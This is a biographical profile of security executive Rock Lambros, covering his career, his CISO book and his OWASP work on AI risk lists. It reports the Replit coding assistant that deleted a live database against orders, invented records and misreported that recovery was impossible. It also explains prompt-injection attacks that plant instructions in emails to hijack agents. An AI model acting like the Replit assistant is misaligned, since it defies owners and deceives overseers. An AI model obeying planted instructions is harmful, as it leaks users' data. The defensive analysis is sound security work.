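# Rock Lambros: security executive, founder of RockCyber and writer on AI security

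## Who is Rock Lambros, and what did he do before he worked on AI?

Kyriakos "Rock" Lambros is an American cybersecurity executive who runs RockCyber, a Denver consultancy he founded in 2018. With Matthew K. Sharp he wrote *The CISO Evolution* (2022), a business book for security executives. People who read about AI security mostly know him from his newsletter, RockCyber Musings, and from OWASP, a community that publishes free security guidance, where he co-leads a list of the main risks in software built on large language models. Before any of this, he spent about twenty years in corporate technology and security jobs, the last at a natural gas company, and he still cites that job as the main reason a board should listen to him.

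A chief information security officer, or CISO, is the executive responsible for protecting an organisation's data and systems. The work is partly technical, but much of it is budgeting and persuasion. The CISO decides which weaknesses to fix first and justifies that order to the people who control the money. Many companies want that judgement but can't justify a full-time salary for it, so they hire a virtual CISO, an outside adviser who does the job part-time or under contract.

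OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community that publishes free security guidance, much of it written by volunteers. It is best known for its "Top 10" lists of common risks, and it now has a branch for generative AI.

That branch increasingly deals with AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to take actions, such as sending an email rather than just drafting it. Agents make an attack called prompt injection more dangerous. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates the two. An attacker can therefore plant a sentence in a web page or email that tells the model to forward the user's files to an outside address, and the model may follow that instruction. A chatbot would only give a bad answer, but an agent with access to the user's mailbox could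 send the files.

AI governance is the set of rules, roles and checks by which an organisation decides how its people may use AI and who is responsible for the results. In RockCyber's *Board & Advisory*, Lambros defines the board's role as taking responsibility for AI as it already does for financial and safety risk. He writes that in practice this means making clear who signs off on a model and giving directors reports they can understand without someone to explain them.

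### From databases to security operations

Almost everything on record about his career comes from Lambros himself, by way of biographies on his company's site, conference pages and podcast notes. Only Stackforce's *Rock Lambros*, a profile on an aggregator site that appears to copy his LinkedIn page, has dates for each job. It is still his own account, at second hand, but it is specific enough to check the looser biographies against. Leaving out teaching and board seats, the list runs like this:

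| Years | Employer | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–1999 | Purchase Pro | Software quality analyst |
| 1998–2000 | Las Vegas Valley Water District | Programmer |
| 2000–2002 | Tririga | Oracle database administrator |
| 2002–2004 | CopperKey Technologies | IT and information security manager |
| 2004 | Wells Fargo | Senior security consultant |
| 2004–2005 | CSC | Principal information security consultant |
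| 2005–2011 | eBay | Staff network security engineer |
| 2011–2013 | General Dynamics Information Technology | Senior manager, information security |
| 2013–2014 | Agilent Technologies | Information security threat manager |
| 2014–2018 | MarkWest Energy Partners | Head of information security |
| 2016–2018 | Marathon Petroleum | Information security manager |
| 2018– | RockCyber | Founder and CEO |

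He studied management information systems at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, from 1995 to 1999. While still a student, he took his first jobs in the city, which were unrelated to security. At the water district, he helped move an application for tracking unclaimed property from an old IBM system to an Oracle database. Security first appears in his job titles in 2002, at CopperKey, a start-up in Arizona. From 2003 to 2007 he also taught network security, computer forensics, Oracle and UNIX at Mesa Community College.

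After that, several of his jobs involved security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for signs of attack and respond to them. At CSC, an IT services firm, Lambros worked with a client, Honeywell, to design and build one. At eBay he led projects that included setting one up. At General Dynamics he ran a combined security and network centre for an organisation with 24,000 users at 280 sites, and at Agilent he drew up the requirements for a new one. He reports results for some of this work, such as 30% less time to restore service and $1.5 million saved at General Dynamics, but there is no outside source for the numbers. Between 2008 and 2010, while at eBay, he also took an MBA at Arizona State University with an emphasis on finance and entrepreneurship.

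The short biographies simplify this history. RockCyber's *Your Trusted Cybersecurity Partners*, an older company page, lists him in "senior roles" at MPLX, eBay, Honeywell and Wells Fargo. The dated list shows Honeywell as a client of his employer. It includes Wells Fargo for part of 2004, but the description ("engineering services company") doesn't fit a bank, so he may have worked there through a contractor, or the entry may contain a mistake. His eBay title, staff network security engineer, is a senior engineering grade, not an executive one. This isn't unusual in a speaker's biography, but "senior roles" here covers jobs ranging from consultant to head of department.

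Sources also differ on how many years of experience he has. *Rock Lambros*, a contributor page at the security trade publication SC Media, gives "over two decades", RockCyber's *About Rock Lambros* gives "nearly three decades", and the summary at the top of the Stackforce profile gives 30 years. By 2026, it is 28 years since his first technology job in 1998 and about 24 since his first job with security in its title. "Nearly three decades in technology and security" is therefore accurate if the two fields are counted together, and 30 is rounded up.

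### MarkWest and the merger

Lambros joined MarkWest Energy Partners in June 2014 as head of information security. MarkWest was a "midstream" company, which means it operated between the well and the customer, and it worked mostly with natural gas from shale fields such as the Marcellus and the Utica. Lambros calls himself the "de facto" CISO in the Stackforce profile and now "the most senior information security leader" on his own site, so he apparently held the top security job without the formal title of CISO. He says he had a budget of $4 million and built the security programme on two standard references, the Top 20 Critical Security Controls (a ranked list of basic defences) and the Cybersecurity Framework of the US standards institute NIST.

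He had been at MarkWest for thirteen months when it agreed to a takeover. On 13 July 2015 Marathon Petroleum (2015) announced that MPLX, a pipeline partnership it sponsored, would acquire MarkWest in a deal that valued it at about $20 billion, including about $4.2 billion of debt. MPLX (2015) announced on 4 December that the deal was complete. MarkWest's units, the partnership equivalent of shares, stopped trading in New York that morning, and the company became a wholly owned subsidiary of MPLX.

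So the deal is real, and "~$20 billion", the figure Lambros uses, is the one Marathon announced. It is not what the deal was worth when it closed. MarkWest's owners were to receive 1.09 MPLX units for each of their own, plus some cash, so the value of the offer moved with MPLX's price. At July prices, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *MPLX, MarkWest to merge in $15.8 billion deal* (2015), the offer came to $78.64 per MarkWest unit, of which $3.37 was cash. That works out at roughly $69 for an MPLX unit. By 3 December an MPLX unit cost $32.63. The parties had raised the cash part to $6.20 in the meantime, but the whole package now came to:

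$$1.09 \times 32.63 + 6.20 \approx 41.77 \text{ dollars per MarkWest unit}$$

Marathon Petroleum's *Unaudited Pro Forma Consolidated Financial Statements*, filed with the US securities regulator, gave a total at closing of about $13.7 billion, including $5.1 billion of debt. The $15.8 billion in the trade journal's headline is the July value excluding debt. The Stackforce profile gives $18 billion, which matches none of these figures.

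I wouldn't fault him for citing $20 billion, because companies and their former staff routinely quote the announced value. But $13.7 billion better reflects the size of the transaction that took place.

When two companies merge, their security team has to open up systems that each company had closed to the other. Staff need accounts on systems they have never used, and an intruder on one network can use each new connection to reach the other. The buyer also inherits any existing problems in the seller's systems, including break-ins nobody has noticed yet. The companies have separate rules for passwords, cloud services and outside suppliers, so somebody has to decide which set to use and move everyone onto it. Meanwhile, people are changing jobs or leaving, and their old access rights remain in place.

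The problem is harder for a gas company because it also runs operational technology, the computers that monitor and control valves, pumps and compressors. Engineers can't restart these at will to install a security fix, and a fault can stop a plant or endanger the people in it. Lambros was responsible for both these systems and ordinary office IT. He says that during the merger he led a $30 million project to integrate the two companies' IT, reviewed Marathon's security standard for cloud services and put it into effect at MarkWest, the acquired company, and moved systems that broke the rules onto ones that complied.

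The dated list also shows him as an information security manager at Marathon from January 2016, in charge of the security work that followed the acquisition. That title sounds lower, though Marathon was a much larger company, and it qualifies his claim to have been MarkWest's top security leader "through" the combination. He held the top post when the parties signed the deal and when it closed. During the integration he was, by title at least, one manager inside Marathon, although he also lists the MarkWest role as lasting until September 2018.

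It also explains why his biographies name different employers. KBKAST's *Episode 209 Deep Dive* (2023), the notes to a podcast interview, names MPLX, "a subsidiary of Marathon Petroleum Corporation", and IIoT Day's *Rock Lambros*, a conference biography, uses the same phrase. His current site names MarkWest instead, which emphasizes the company where he was in charge. Both names are defensible because MarkWest belonged to MPLX after December 2015.

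Outside documents confirm the deal but not his part in it. No public statement from MarkWest, MPLX or Marathon, and no press report from the time, seems to name him as head of security. MPLX's closing announcement names the MarkWest executives who moved across, but only those at executive vice-president level or above, so his absence from it means little. The role is plausible, and his descriptions of it are broadly consistent over the years, but the only evidence for it is his own account. The same is true of the budget, the integration project and, since every biography presumably relies on him, the two degrees.

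### RockCyber

Lambros says he founded RockCyber in May 2018, four months before his jobs at Marathon and MarkWest ended. In its first years the firm sold general security advice. Its older company page describes a team of "seasoned experts" with solutions fitted to each client, and in the Colorado Technology Association's *Member Directory* the firm advertises aligning security with business strategy. Neither description mentions AI. According to the notes to *Helping CISOs Communicate Their Way To Positive Outcomes*, an episode of the podcast Risk & Reels, Lambros himself worked as a virtual CISO and coached other CISOs. He also took part regularly in conferences, and co-chaired the Rocky Mountain Information Security Conference from 2015 to 2017.

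The KBKAST notes help date the change in his business. In September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT came out, they listed the frameworks he had worked with, including the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, ISO 27001 and the payment card industry's standard, all of which concern conventional security. By November 2026 he was offering boards NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the EU AI Act and ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, alongside the older NIST framework. Much of the underlying service looks the same to me: he compares a company's actual practice with a framework its auditors already recognise, then tells the directors where the gaps are and what they could cost.

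In November 2026, RockCyber's home page offered Lambros's services in three roles. He takes board and advisory seats, works a few days a month as a virtual CISO for companies not ready to hire one full-time, and serves as a fractional Chief AI Officer, a part-time executive responsible for both the risks and the opportunities of AI across a company. He describes his clients as mid-sized and large companies putting AI into production, their boards, and the venture capital and private equity funds that invest in them. For the funds, he also examines takeover targets, estimating what it would cost to repair a company's AI and security weaknesses and whether a finding is bad enough to renegotiate the price. The page now mostly says "I" where an older version said "team", though he says he can also place another leader in a client's security or AI post. Since February 2026 he has also worked at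 the AI security company Zenity.

Lambros sells his services on accountability. He writes on the home page that most AI governance comes from people "who never had to answer for it when it breaks", and he says he has. He cites his job at MarkWest as evidence. That is a fair credential for the general skill, since a security chief in a merger has to defend risky decisions to people with a lot of money at stake. But the job was in information security at a gas company, and it ended in 2018. He describes no AI governance work there, so a board that hires him for AI is relying on the experience to carry over.

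## What does "The CISO Evolution" teach security executives?

*The CISO Evolution: Business Knowledge for Cybersecurity Executives* (Sharp and Lambros, 2022) sets out how Lambros thinks a security chief should deal with a board. The 416-page book came out before he sold AI advice to boards. Wiley, the publisher, dates the hardcover to April 2022. Booksellers give dates from January onwards, probably because the formats came out separately, with the e-book on 13 January and the audiobook in March.

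Co-author Matthew K. Sharp trained as an electrical and computer engineer and worked for years as a security consultant. He then ran information security at Crocs. When the book came out, he was CISO of Logicworks, which runs cloud systems for other businesses. He has since taken fifteen months off and become CISO of the software company Xactly, according to 7AI's page for its podcast interview with him, *Fifteen Months Away*.

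The idea for the book came from a conversation at the RSA security conference in 2020. In TechTarget's *A 'CISO evolution' means connecting business value to security*, an interview with both authors, Sharp recalls that only Lambros came to a speaking slot there, so the two talked about problems such as budgeting for cloud security, where costs change constantly. Both had heard many speakers tell CISOs to "speak the language of the business", but none who could explain how. Lambros suggested they write the explanation themselves.

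Lambros told TechTarget that security leaders often lack basic business knowledge, such as how to analyze a financial statement or what EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) is and why it matters to them. Without that knowledge, he said, they can't follow how their company creates value or discuss it in a boardroom. He and his co-author both have MBAs, but he didn't think every CISO should spend $60,000 to $100,000 on one. He called the book a "cheat sheet" for CISOs without one.

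The opening of chapter 4, in O'Reilly's *Value Creation*, states the book's thesis that until a company can connect its security work to the value that work protects or creates, "your budget will be a function of compliance". The company will pay for what auditors and regulators demand and not much else. Lambros illustrates this in RockCyber's *Don't be THAT CISO!!!* with a scene in which a CISO finally gets to address the board and talks about vulnerabilities, threats and incidents. The chair of the audit committee then asks how the company makes money, and the CISO can't answer.

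Most of the support for the thesis is the authors' own experience. Sharp says in a podcast interview, Cloud Security Today's *Book review*, that his team at Crocs fixed about 10,000 vulnerabilities in his first 120 days, but that he damaged so many relationships along the way that everything afterwards was harder. That is a good argument for learning to work with colleagues, but it has little to do with the book's lessons on reading a balance sheet.

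### From the company's value to a business case

The book has three parts and twelve chapters. Part I covers finance, strategy tools, decisions, valuation and the business case. Part II covers communication, including how to turn cyber risk into business risk, and Part III covers relationships, hiring, managing people and negotiation. According to O'Reilly's *Introduction*, each chapter has at least one MBA-style case study told from the CISO's position.

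Sharp and Lambros want a CISO to start with how outsiders value the company. O'Reilly's *Articulating the Business Case* lists the three methods they teach. An asset-based valuation adds up what the company owns and subtracts what it owes. A market-based valuation is based on what buyers pay for similar companies, often as a multiple of EBITDA. A discounted cash flow valuation estimates the cash the company will produce in future years and reduces each year's amount, because money that arrives later is worth less today.

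The method matters for security spending because it multiplies the effect of annual costs on a company's value. If investors value a company at ten times EBITDA, for example, a new security subscription at $1 million a year lowers EBITDA by $1 million and the company's value by $10 million. If the same subscription lets the company sell to hospitals and earn an extra $2 million a year, the company's value instead rises by $10 million. Equipment bought outright mostly appears as depreciation, which EBITDA leaves out. A CISO who knows this can see why a finance chief might turn down one proposal and approve another that costs the same.

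The CISO starts with the company's valuation and works back to what drives it. A fast-growing company cares most about new revenue, while an established one with thin margins cares about costs. The Cloud Security Today interview includes an example from the analyst Paul Proctor about a business with a fleet of trucks. Preventing computer downtime keeps the trucks moving, which brings in revenue, and investors pay for revenue growth. The chief executive therefore has a reason to look at "hours of downtime prevented."

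The next step is to ask for money. Sharp's example in the same interview is a programme to secure the company's own software. He would argue that customers stay with software they trust, and that banks and healthcare companies won't buy until the product meets certain compliance rules. The usual pitch is that the production code is full of "highs and criticals", the top grades of vulnerability. Before the meeting, the CISO finds out who influences the decision-maker, what the decision-maker is already trying to achieve and which biases are likely to get in the way. The CISO also works out the probable objections. Sharp acknowledges that the finance chief's objection may be right, in which case the proposal has to change.

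Some of this is persuasion, and Sharp is open about it. He wants CISOs to use "choice architecture", which means arranging options so that people are more likely to pick the one you prefer. His other advice is more cooperative. The negotiation chapter draws on Chris Voss, a former FBI hostage negotiator, and teaches CISOs to treat a disagreement as a problem both sides are trying to solve. The two approaches conflict a little, since a CISO who has already arranged the choices isn't quite solving the problem jointly.

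### Deciding how much risk to accept

*How to define cyber-risk appetite as a security leader*, an excerpt from chapter 6 by Sharp and Lambros, contains the method that is most clearly Lambros's own, because he wrote the passage. It uses definitions from COSO, which publishes guidance on company-wide risk management. Risk appetite is the type and amount of risk a company will accept in pursuit of value. Risk tolerance is narrower, covering how far results on a particular objective may vary before someone has to act. Risk capacity is the total risk the company could absorb.

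The CISO starts with the company's general appetite for risk. Lambros's sample company has a low appetite for anything that hurts its brand and a moderate one for risks it takes to innovate. One of its tolerances is that no more than 10% of the critical components for a certain product may come from outside the United States. The CISO then agrees on a matching statement for security with the chief executive, the finance chief and a steering committee. The sample company has a low appetite for losing intellectual property or consumer data and for access control failures, so it requires multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password, on every system that holds internal or more sensitive data.

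This connects a technical rule to something the directors have already agreed to, which is useful when a department asks for an exemption. But a director can't tell from the word "low" whether one minor data leak a year is acceptable, and the security statement has nothing as definite as the 10% limit on components.

Lambros calls a key performance indicator "leading" and a key risk indicator "lagging", meaning that the risk indicator describes the past. But risk managers usually treat risk indicators as early warnings, and his own example works that way too. When the share of systems with current security fixes falls below 80%, confirmed incidents rise by 60% from one month to the next, so anyone who sees coverage slipping towards 80% has time to act.

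### A purchase in technical terms and in money

O'Reilly's *Translating Cyber Risk into Business Risk*, the opening of chapter 7, says that boards respond to money, whether earned or saved. *Evolving Cyberrisk Practices to Meet Board-level Reporting Needs*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and risk managers, shows why they often don't respond to technical figures. If 95% of staff meet the standard for security awareness, directors can't tell whether to worry that it isn't 99% until someone estimates how much more the company can expect to lose each year at 95% than at 99%.

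The same translation works for a purchase. The costs and total benefit below come from the FAIR Institute's *Bringing Financial Discipline to Cyber-Risk Decisions*. The institute promotes Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method for estimating cyber risk in money. The probabilities and discount rate are added here as an illustration.

In technical terms, the CISO wants a better email filter because too many fraudulent messages reach the staff. The filter costs $700,000 to buy and $100,000 a year to run. To put the benefit in money, suppose that a serious break-in by email would cost the company $20 million, and that the filter cuts the yearly chance of one from 30% to 10%. The expected loss it avoids each year is:

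$$(0.30 - 0.10) \times 20 = 4 \text{ million dollars}$$

Over three years, the company avoids $12 million in expected losses and spends $1 million, for a net benefit of $11 million. The FAIR Institute article calls this amount the "return on security investment", or ROSI, but its formula divides the net benefit by the cost, which gives 11, or 1,100%.

Neither figure allows for time. Net present value does, by reducing later amounts. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the calculation in millions of dollars is:

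$$-0.7 + \frac{3.9}{1.1} + \frac{3.9}{1.1^2} + \frac{3.9}{1.1^3} \approx 9.0$$

The $3.9 million is each year's avoided loss minus the running cost. Directors can compare $9 million with what they would get from a new warehouse or sales team, which they couldn't do with a count of fraudulent emails.

### When nobody knows the odds

Almost everything in that result depends on the 30% and the 10%. Sharp and Lambros open chapter 3 with a line from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, printed in O'Reilly's *Business Decisions*, which defines courage as "willingness to take the risk once you know the odds". With a rare attack, a company usually doesn't know them. This is how the filter looks if break-ins are less common than the CISO believes:

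| Yearly chance without the filter | Yearly chance with it | Expected loss avoided per year | Net present value over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | $4 million | $9.0 million |
| 3% | 1% | $400,000 | $0.05 million |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | $200,000 | −$0.45 million |

The company can't tell from its own history which row is right. It would go five years without a break-in about 86% of the time if the yearly chance were 3%, and about 95% of the time if it were 1%, so five quiet years are very little evidence of whether the filter did anything. Chapter 7 cites IBM's figure of $3.86 million for the average cost of a data breach in 2020, but a company can learn little about its own likely loss from an average over many companies, and nothing about its chance of having a breach.

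In the Cloud Security Today interview, Sharp suggests handling uncertainty with a Monte Carlo analysis. The CISO enters a range for each uncertain number instead of a single guess. A computer then draws from those ranges thousands of times and shows how often the investment pays off. The FAIR Institute's *Measuring Return on Risk Reduction* (2026) likewise follows its financial measures with a step that examines uncertainty, which inputs change the answer most, and whether better information is worth paying for.

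That is better than a single number, but the simulation can't be more reliable than the ranges people put into it, and the person choosing them is often the one asking for the budget. Sharp's partial reply is that a structured method lets an independent colleague go through the same steps and, he hopes, reach the same conclusion. It also helps to work out the smallest benefit at which the purchase would still pay for itself. For the filter, that is about $381,000 a year, less than a tenth of the original estimate. Directors who can't judge whether $4 million is right may still be fairly confident that the true figure is above $381,000.

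Defenders of quantification can also point out that a company has to set a security budget anyway, and that leaving the estimate unwritten doesn't improve it. They can cite cases where the numbers led to less spending. FAIR Institute's *From Heat Maps to Business Decisions* (2026) reports that managers at Aboitiz Power, an electricity company, saved $1.3 million by cutting expensive protections where an attack would do little damage. Such savings counter the suspicion that CISOs only use these figures to ask for more money. They are weaker evidence that the company stayed equally safe, because the claim that risk remained within limits relies on the same kind of estimate.

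### Harm that the company doesn't pay for

Even a perfect estimate of a company's losses would leave out some of the harm to other people. Suppose a clinic loses the records of 500,000 patients, and each patient suffers $200 worth of fraud and wasted time, for a total of $100 million. If fines, lawsuits and lost business cost the clinic $10 million, it counts only that $10 million, and a protection that costs $15 million looks like a waste of money. A gas plant's calculation could leave out harm to its neighbours in the same way.

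Regulation is one of the main ways to make a company take that harm into account, which complicates the book's complaint about budgets that follow compliance. Some of the spending that a CISO can't link to the company's own value may protect everyone else. FAIR Institute's *The Value Conversations CISOs Should Be Having* partly allows for this. Work done purely to comply may still be necessary, and the CISO should budget for it as compliance instead of presenting it as a reduction in risk.

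Lambros's sample risk appetite statement goes a little further. The imaginary company in it won't put cost above its "core beliefs", and it ranks sustainability above revenue and growth. A rule like that can stop directors from risking people's safety to save money, whatever the expected loss. But the statement begins with the importance of the brand and bases its low appetite for losing consumer data on that, so customers are protected because hurting them would hurt the company. Protection for people whose injuries would never affect the brand depends on what the directors include in the core beliefs.

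### Reception

The warmest praise for *The CISO Evolution* comes from an endorsement in the publisher's promotional material, in which Richard Seiersen calls it "the mini-MBA we all need." Seiersen has written books on measuring cyber risk and advocates putting figures on it, so he was likely to be sympathetic.

Independent coverage of the book consists mostly of interviews and reading lists. The authors discussed it in CyberWire's *Interview Selects 2.25.22* (2022) and ITSPmagazine's *The CISO Evolution*, and Help Net Security's *The CISO's bookshelf* lists it among ten must-reads for security leaders. Matt Chiodi, who hosts the Cloud Security Today podcast, gave the closest thing to a review. While talking to one of the authors, he said he had expected another technical book and praised this one for explaining financial terms without losing the connection to security. Sharp's RSA Conference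 speaker biography, *Matthew Sharp*, is the only evidence connecting the book to the Cybersecurity Canon, a list of recommended books in the field.

A bookseller's page for *The CISO Evolution* shows a Goodreads average of 3.97 out of 5 from only 36 ratings, with five written reviews. No outside expert seems to have published a detailed critical review of the book or publicly checked its financial teaching chapter by chapter.

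The general idea has gained more support than those numbers suggest. Livingston, an editor at the trade site SearchSecurity, quotes a forecast that by 2028 business acumen will be the main thing that distinguishes high-performing CISOs from their peers in top management. Neither that forecast, which is about careers, nor the book's reception provides evidence on whether companies with such CISOs suffer fewer or smaller breaches.

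## How did he move into AI security, and what has he done at OWASP?

Lambros turned to AI sometime between his KBKAST interview in September 2023 and the autumn of 2024, and his firm began selling help with AI governance. RockCyber's service page, *AI Governance Program and Development*, is undated but mentions ISO 42001, which came out in December 2023, so this version is probably no older than that. The earliest dated evidence is his move onto the advisory board of Valusync, a financial technology company, which he joined in November 2024 to advise on AI and security, according to the Stackforce copy of his career profile.

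On its service page, the firm promises to align a client's AI with seven very different frameworks, including the EU AI Act, which is binding law, and UNESCO's principles on AI ethics, which are a statement of values. The most concrete item it offers is a central inventory of the client's AI applications. This is a sensible first step, because a company needs to know which AI systems it has before it can govern them.

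He has since earned the AIGP (AI Governance Professional) certificate, which tests knowledge of AI law and governance practice. He is also working on a master's degree in applied data science and AI at the University of Denver, which he expects to finish in December 2026. The degree probably matters more, because his earlier degrees, in information systems and business, would not have taught him much about how a machine-learning model works or why it fails.

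His research papers date from the same period. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025), which has eleven authors, describes a platform for supervising AI agents. It builds on NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which has four functions. These are Govern (settling who is responsible), Map (identifying what could go wrong in a particular setting), Measure (analyzing and tracking those risks) and Manage (deciding what to do about them). The platform assigns existing security frameworks to Map, Measure and Manage and covers Govern with its own controls. The paper includes screenshots of a prototype but reports no test of whether it stops an attack. Lambros is also a named author of *LAAF*, a March 2026 paper on AI security.

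### The job at Zenity

Zenity sells software that companies use to secure and control their AI agents. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that it had raised $125 million in a funding round and had 230 employees, with research in Tel Aviv and operations in New York. Zenity focuses mostly on regulated industries such as banking, health care and energy.

Lambros is Zenity's Director of AI Standards and Governance. Only the Stackforce profile dates his arrival, to February 2026, and it gives his title as Director of AI Security and Governance. The date is consistent with a December 2025 press release, in which OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) quotes him as chief executive and founder of RockCyber, without mentioning Zenity.

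He appears to still work at Zenity. The company's author page describes the post as current and includes his article on an OWASP list that came out in August 2026. RSA Conference's speaker profile, *Kyriakos Lambros*, lists his jobs at both Zenity and RockCyber, so he has kept RockCyber going.

On the "About" page of RockCyber's site, Lambros writes that he is taking the master's because he "would rather understand how the models fail than take a vendor's word". The page does not mention that he works for Zenity, a vendor.

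His job, according to the description Stackforce reproduces, is to turn Zenity's research into contributions to OWASP and similar bodies, and to take leadership roles in them. He is also expected to set up "feedback loops" between standards, Zenity's product and its customers, and to publish and speak in ways that bring in potential sales.

### How OWASP writes its guidance

The OWASP GenAI Security Project grew out of a single list, the Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications, which Steve Wilson of the security company Exabeam started in 2023. The project now has several initiatives, each with its own leads and volunteers. According to the page for one of them, the *Agentic AI Security Initiative*, volunteers join workstreams, talk on Slack and meet on a regular call. They draft a document together and comment on each other's text, and outside organisations can respond before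 publication.

An expert review group also checks the guidance on agents. Its members include staff of NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Cisco and Oracle, and Zenity's chief technology officer, Michael Bargury. In the slides *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), the initiative's co-lead, names JPMorgan, Airbus and Britain's financial regulator among those consulted on the list of risks for agents.

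The project advertises more than 30,000 members, but that figure counts its LinkedIn members. The number of people who contribute to a document is in the hundreds at most, and Lambros is one of the far fewer who lead one. His name is misspelled as *Rock Lambrose* in the heading of OWASP's own profile of him, in the December press release and on the initiative's page, so anyone checking his role will need to search for both spellings.

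### The 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications

Lambros's most prominent role is co-leading this list with Wilson. According to Stackforce, he took it on in April 2026, two months after joining Zenity and four months before the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) appeared on 3 August. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* independently names the two men as project leads. But the ranking is the group's work, since hundreds of people contributed and the list had two earlier editions.

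Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a company that sells application security tools, sets out the new order:

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Text that the model reads acts as an instruction |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The application reveals confidential data |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs |
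| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A model or software package from outside brings in a flaw or malicious code |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone corrupts the training data or the model |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Attackers run up computing costs or overload the service |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | People or programs act on a confident wrong answer |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Outsiders extract instructions or other material that users don't normally see |
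| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Attackers exploit the store of documents that the model searches |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Other software runs or displays the model's output without checking it |

Hidden context exposure broadens the 2025 entry on system prompt leakage, which covered only the developer's standing instructions to the model. The new entry also covers material such as tool descriptions and policy text that the application retrieves for the model.

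Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. This time the team also collected 7,714 incidents from public records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote counted for about 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%.

The two sources disagreed most usefully about prompt injection. Voters put it first, but on the incident record alone it would have missed the top ten. If the team had simply averaged the ranks, its best possible score would have been:

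$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 11 = 3.5$$

If the team had weighted ranks, sensitive information disclosure, which both sources seem to have placed second, would have scored 2 and taken the top spot. So the team either weighted something else, such as vote totals, where a big lead counts for more, or used its own judgement to keep prompt injection first.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports OWASP's explanation for the low incident count, which is that companies fight prompt injection hard, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may well be true, but the count can't confirm it, because it would be just as low if practitioners overrated the danger. Testing the same applications with and without their defences would give better evidence. The count could also miss some cases because of how they are classified,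 since an attack that starts with a planted instruction and ends with stolen files might be recorded as a data leak.

Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data. It rose only two places because the vote weighs three times as much. Misinformation could matter more as models gain tools, because an agent that invents a software flaw might change a working system to fix it, whereas a chatbot would waste a reader's time.

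Excessive agency had support from both sources. The usual example is an assistant that only needs to read documents but can also delete them. OWASP advises developers to give a model fewer tools, with narrower functions and permissions. This advice follows from the principle behind the whole list, that developers should assume somebody will eventually fool the model and build the surrounding system so that little harm results.

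Lambros can be linked more closely to one part of the document, the boundary between a model that serves as a component in an application, which this list covers, and a model that acts through tools and memory, which a separate list for agents covers. The 2026 edition is the first to draw that boundary. In the spring, before publication, his profile described it as a core part of his work. That is good evidence that he worked on it, though not that he thought of it first.

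### The work on AI agents

OWASP released the separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on 10 December 2025 after more than a year of work by over 100 contributors. Its entries include hijacking an agent's goal, misusing its tools and abusing its access rights. Others apply to groups of agents, such as forged messages between them or one agent's error spreading to the rest. Goal hijacking can start with an instruction planted in an email. In Sotiropoulos's example, asking an assistant to summarize the conversation triggers the attack, without the victim having to click on anything.

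Lambros had a smaller part in this list. Its co-leads included Sotiropoulos and Keren Katz, and Zenity's page lists him as a reviewer. In the press release, Lambros described a shift from preventing bad outputs to "preventing cascading failures across autonomous systems."

He also belongs to the core team of the Agentic Security Initiative, the group that produced the list. Sotiropoulos's slides show nine people on the team. Stackforce dates his membership to January 2026, but the AAGATE paper listed him as a core team member in October 2025, so the January date is probably when his role for the new year began.

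His larger contribution there is to *The State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, a survey of threats, safeguards and laws. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* describes the 2026 edition as a practical guide for developers, security staff and decision-makers. Lambros writes on his own site that he co-led the report, but the Stackforce profile credits him more narrowly with co-leading its governance track. Zenity's *AMA Webinar*, a page for a question-and-answer session with the report's authors, lists him alongside Katz and staff from two other AI security companies, Pillar and HiveTrace.

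The first edition, from July 2025, mostly described attacks that seemed plausible. The edition published a year later cited known flaws, vendors' warnings or breach reports for nearly every category of risk, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. It also added a running list of incidents, a model of how companies' use of agents matures, and sections on agents' identities and on tracing where their components come from.

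Several of the incidents started with something the agent's developers trusted. In March 2026 attackers put a backdoor into LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent frameworks to language models. The compromised version was downloaded nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it was available. In another case, the maker of a connector for an email service published fifteen clean versions before adding a line of code that copied data out.

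Prompt injection contributes to six of the ten categories on the agentic list. The report includes two rules of thumb for limiting it. The programmer Simon Willison warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out, because a single planted instruction can then make the agent steal the data. Under Meta's "Rule of Two," an agent may have any two of these without supervision but needs human approval for all three. For example, if an agent reads a customer's records and incoming email, a person would need to approve each outgoing message.

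Help Net Security presents coding agents as the centre of the problem, and 28 of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks are coding agents. Published security warnings support that view less well. The five projects with the most warnings had 118 in total, of which the workflow tool n8n had 57 and the two coding agents, Claude Code and Roo-Code, together had only 33. These counts also depend on how hard people look for flaws and how openly each project reports them, so a high count doesn't prove that a product is less safe.

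The report's most ambitious argument is that companies can no longer leave AI safety and AI security to separate teams. Its example is a coding assistant at the software company Replit, which in 2025 deleted a live database despite orders to change nothing, invented thousands of records and wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. No attacker was involved, but one could have used the same permissions to do the same damage. The argument is strong on containing harm, since tighter permissions help in both cases. It is weaker on prevention, because filtering hostile text won't help with an assistant that ignores its owner's instructions unprompted.

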